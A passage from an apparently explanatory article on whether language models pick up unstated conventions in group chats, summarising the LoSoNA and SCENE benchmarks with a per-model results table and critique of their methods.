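Rerunning the debate with the same habits and GPT-5.6 Sol as the newcomer would show how much depends on the model. If it still copied "velmish", the clearer sanctions in NormGym would be the likelier explanation. Counting how often newcomers in NormGym pause after each step would give a copying rate to compare with the debate's.

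### Group chats without a hint

The debate modules and NormGym both direct the model's attention to the group's behaviour, but an ordinary group chat does not. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested eight models on 38 invented chats of 20 to 34 messages. In each chat, two or three messages show the members following an unstated convention, such as meeting bad news with practical questions instead of sympathy, deflecting praise, or naming a risk before agreeing to a plan. The model then writes the next message as a member of the group. Nobody sanctions anyone, so the conventions are not enforced norms in the strict sense.

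By default, the models followed the convention in an average of 33.2% of the chats, where a chat counted as a success if at least two of three sampled replies complied. Asking them to fit the group's tone and habits barely changed the average (32.2%), but telling them that there might be "a repeated local pattern or norm" raised it to 46.1%.

| Model | Default | Told a local norm may exist |
|---|---|---|
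| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average of the other six models rises only from about 30% to 34%. Winiarek and colleagues also report that the hint fixed two of Qwen's failures and turned seven of its successes into failures. That would have lowered Qwen's score, but the table shows it unchanged.

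The chats contained enough information for models to score well. During development, the researchers found that prompts telling models to find earlier messages like the last one and imitate the response could bring scores close to the maximum. By default, the models lacked a reason to treat the other members' behaviour as a guide to their own.

The default score may even overstate how much the models learned from the chat. Winiarek and colleagues kept only chats in which a Gemini model broke the convention when it hadn't seen the demonstrations. Other models might have followed some of the conventions without demonstrations, but the study doesn't report their scores in that condition. On the other hand, the judge, another Gemini model, was stricter than a human. In a check of 100 replies, it accepted 29%, while the human accepted 38%. Rescoring with Claude Opus 4.8 left the main pattern unchanged.

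### Group chats with sanctions

The companion benchmark *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) adds sanctions by placing six models in live chats with simulated members who react when a model breaks a hidden norm. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down or apologised after 84.3% of sanctions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%, compared with 57.6% to 71.9% for four open models. Direct criticism worked better than mockery. But chat models readily apologise when someone objects, so these responses don't show that a model has worked out the rule.

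A second measure is closer to norm inference. For Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more demonstrations came before the first breach, the fewer breaches followed it (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The open models showed no clear relationship. The correlations could also arise because some norms are easier to follow by default. When a norm is easy to follow, the first breach tends to come late, after many demonstrations, and later breaches tend to be rare. Varying the number of demonstrations at random would remove this problem.

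The six models' default behaviour strongly affected whether they complied with the group's expectations. They complied 99.3% of the time when the group expected informal address, but only 64.3% of the time when it expected formal address.

### What models infer by default

These results suggest that models do not reliably adopt a group's standard just because they have seen it. Some models can adopt it when given a hint to look for it, as Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the group chats. Their success is partly instruction following, since the hint provides the idea that the group's conduct should guide the reply. Other models hardly benefit from the hint, so they may also have trouble identifying the standard or applying it.

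Models that learn weakly from a group's behaviour might still follow the same pattern if it appeared in their own earlier answers, because other members' messages are evidence about the model's own role only if the same standard applies to everyone. An experimenter could test this by attributing the demonstrations in a LoSoNA chat to the model's own character and leaving the rest of the chat unchanged. A sharp rise in the default score would mean that the models had already detected the pattern but had not applied it to themselves, while a score still near a third would mean that they had probably not detected it.
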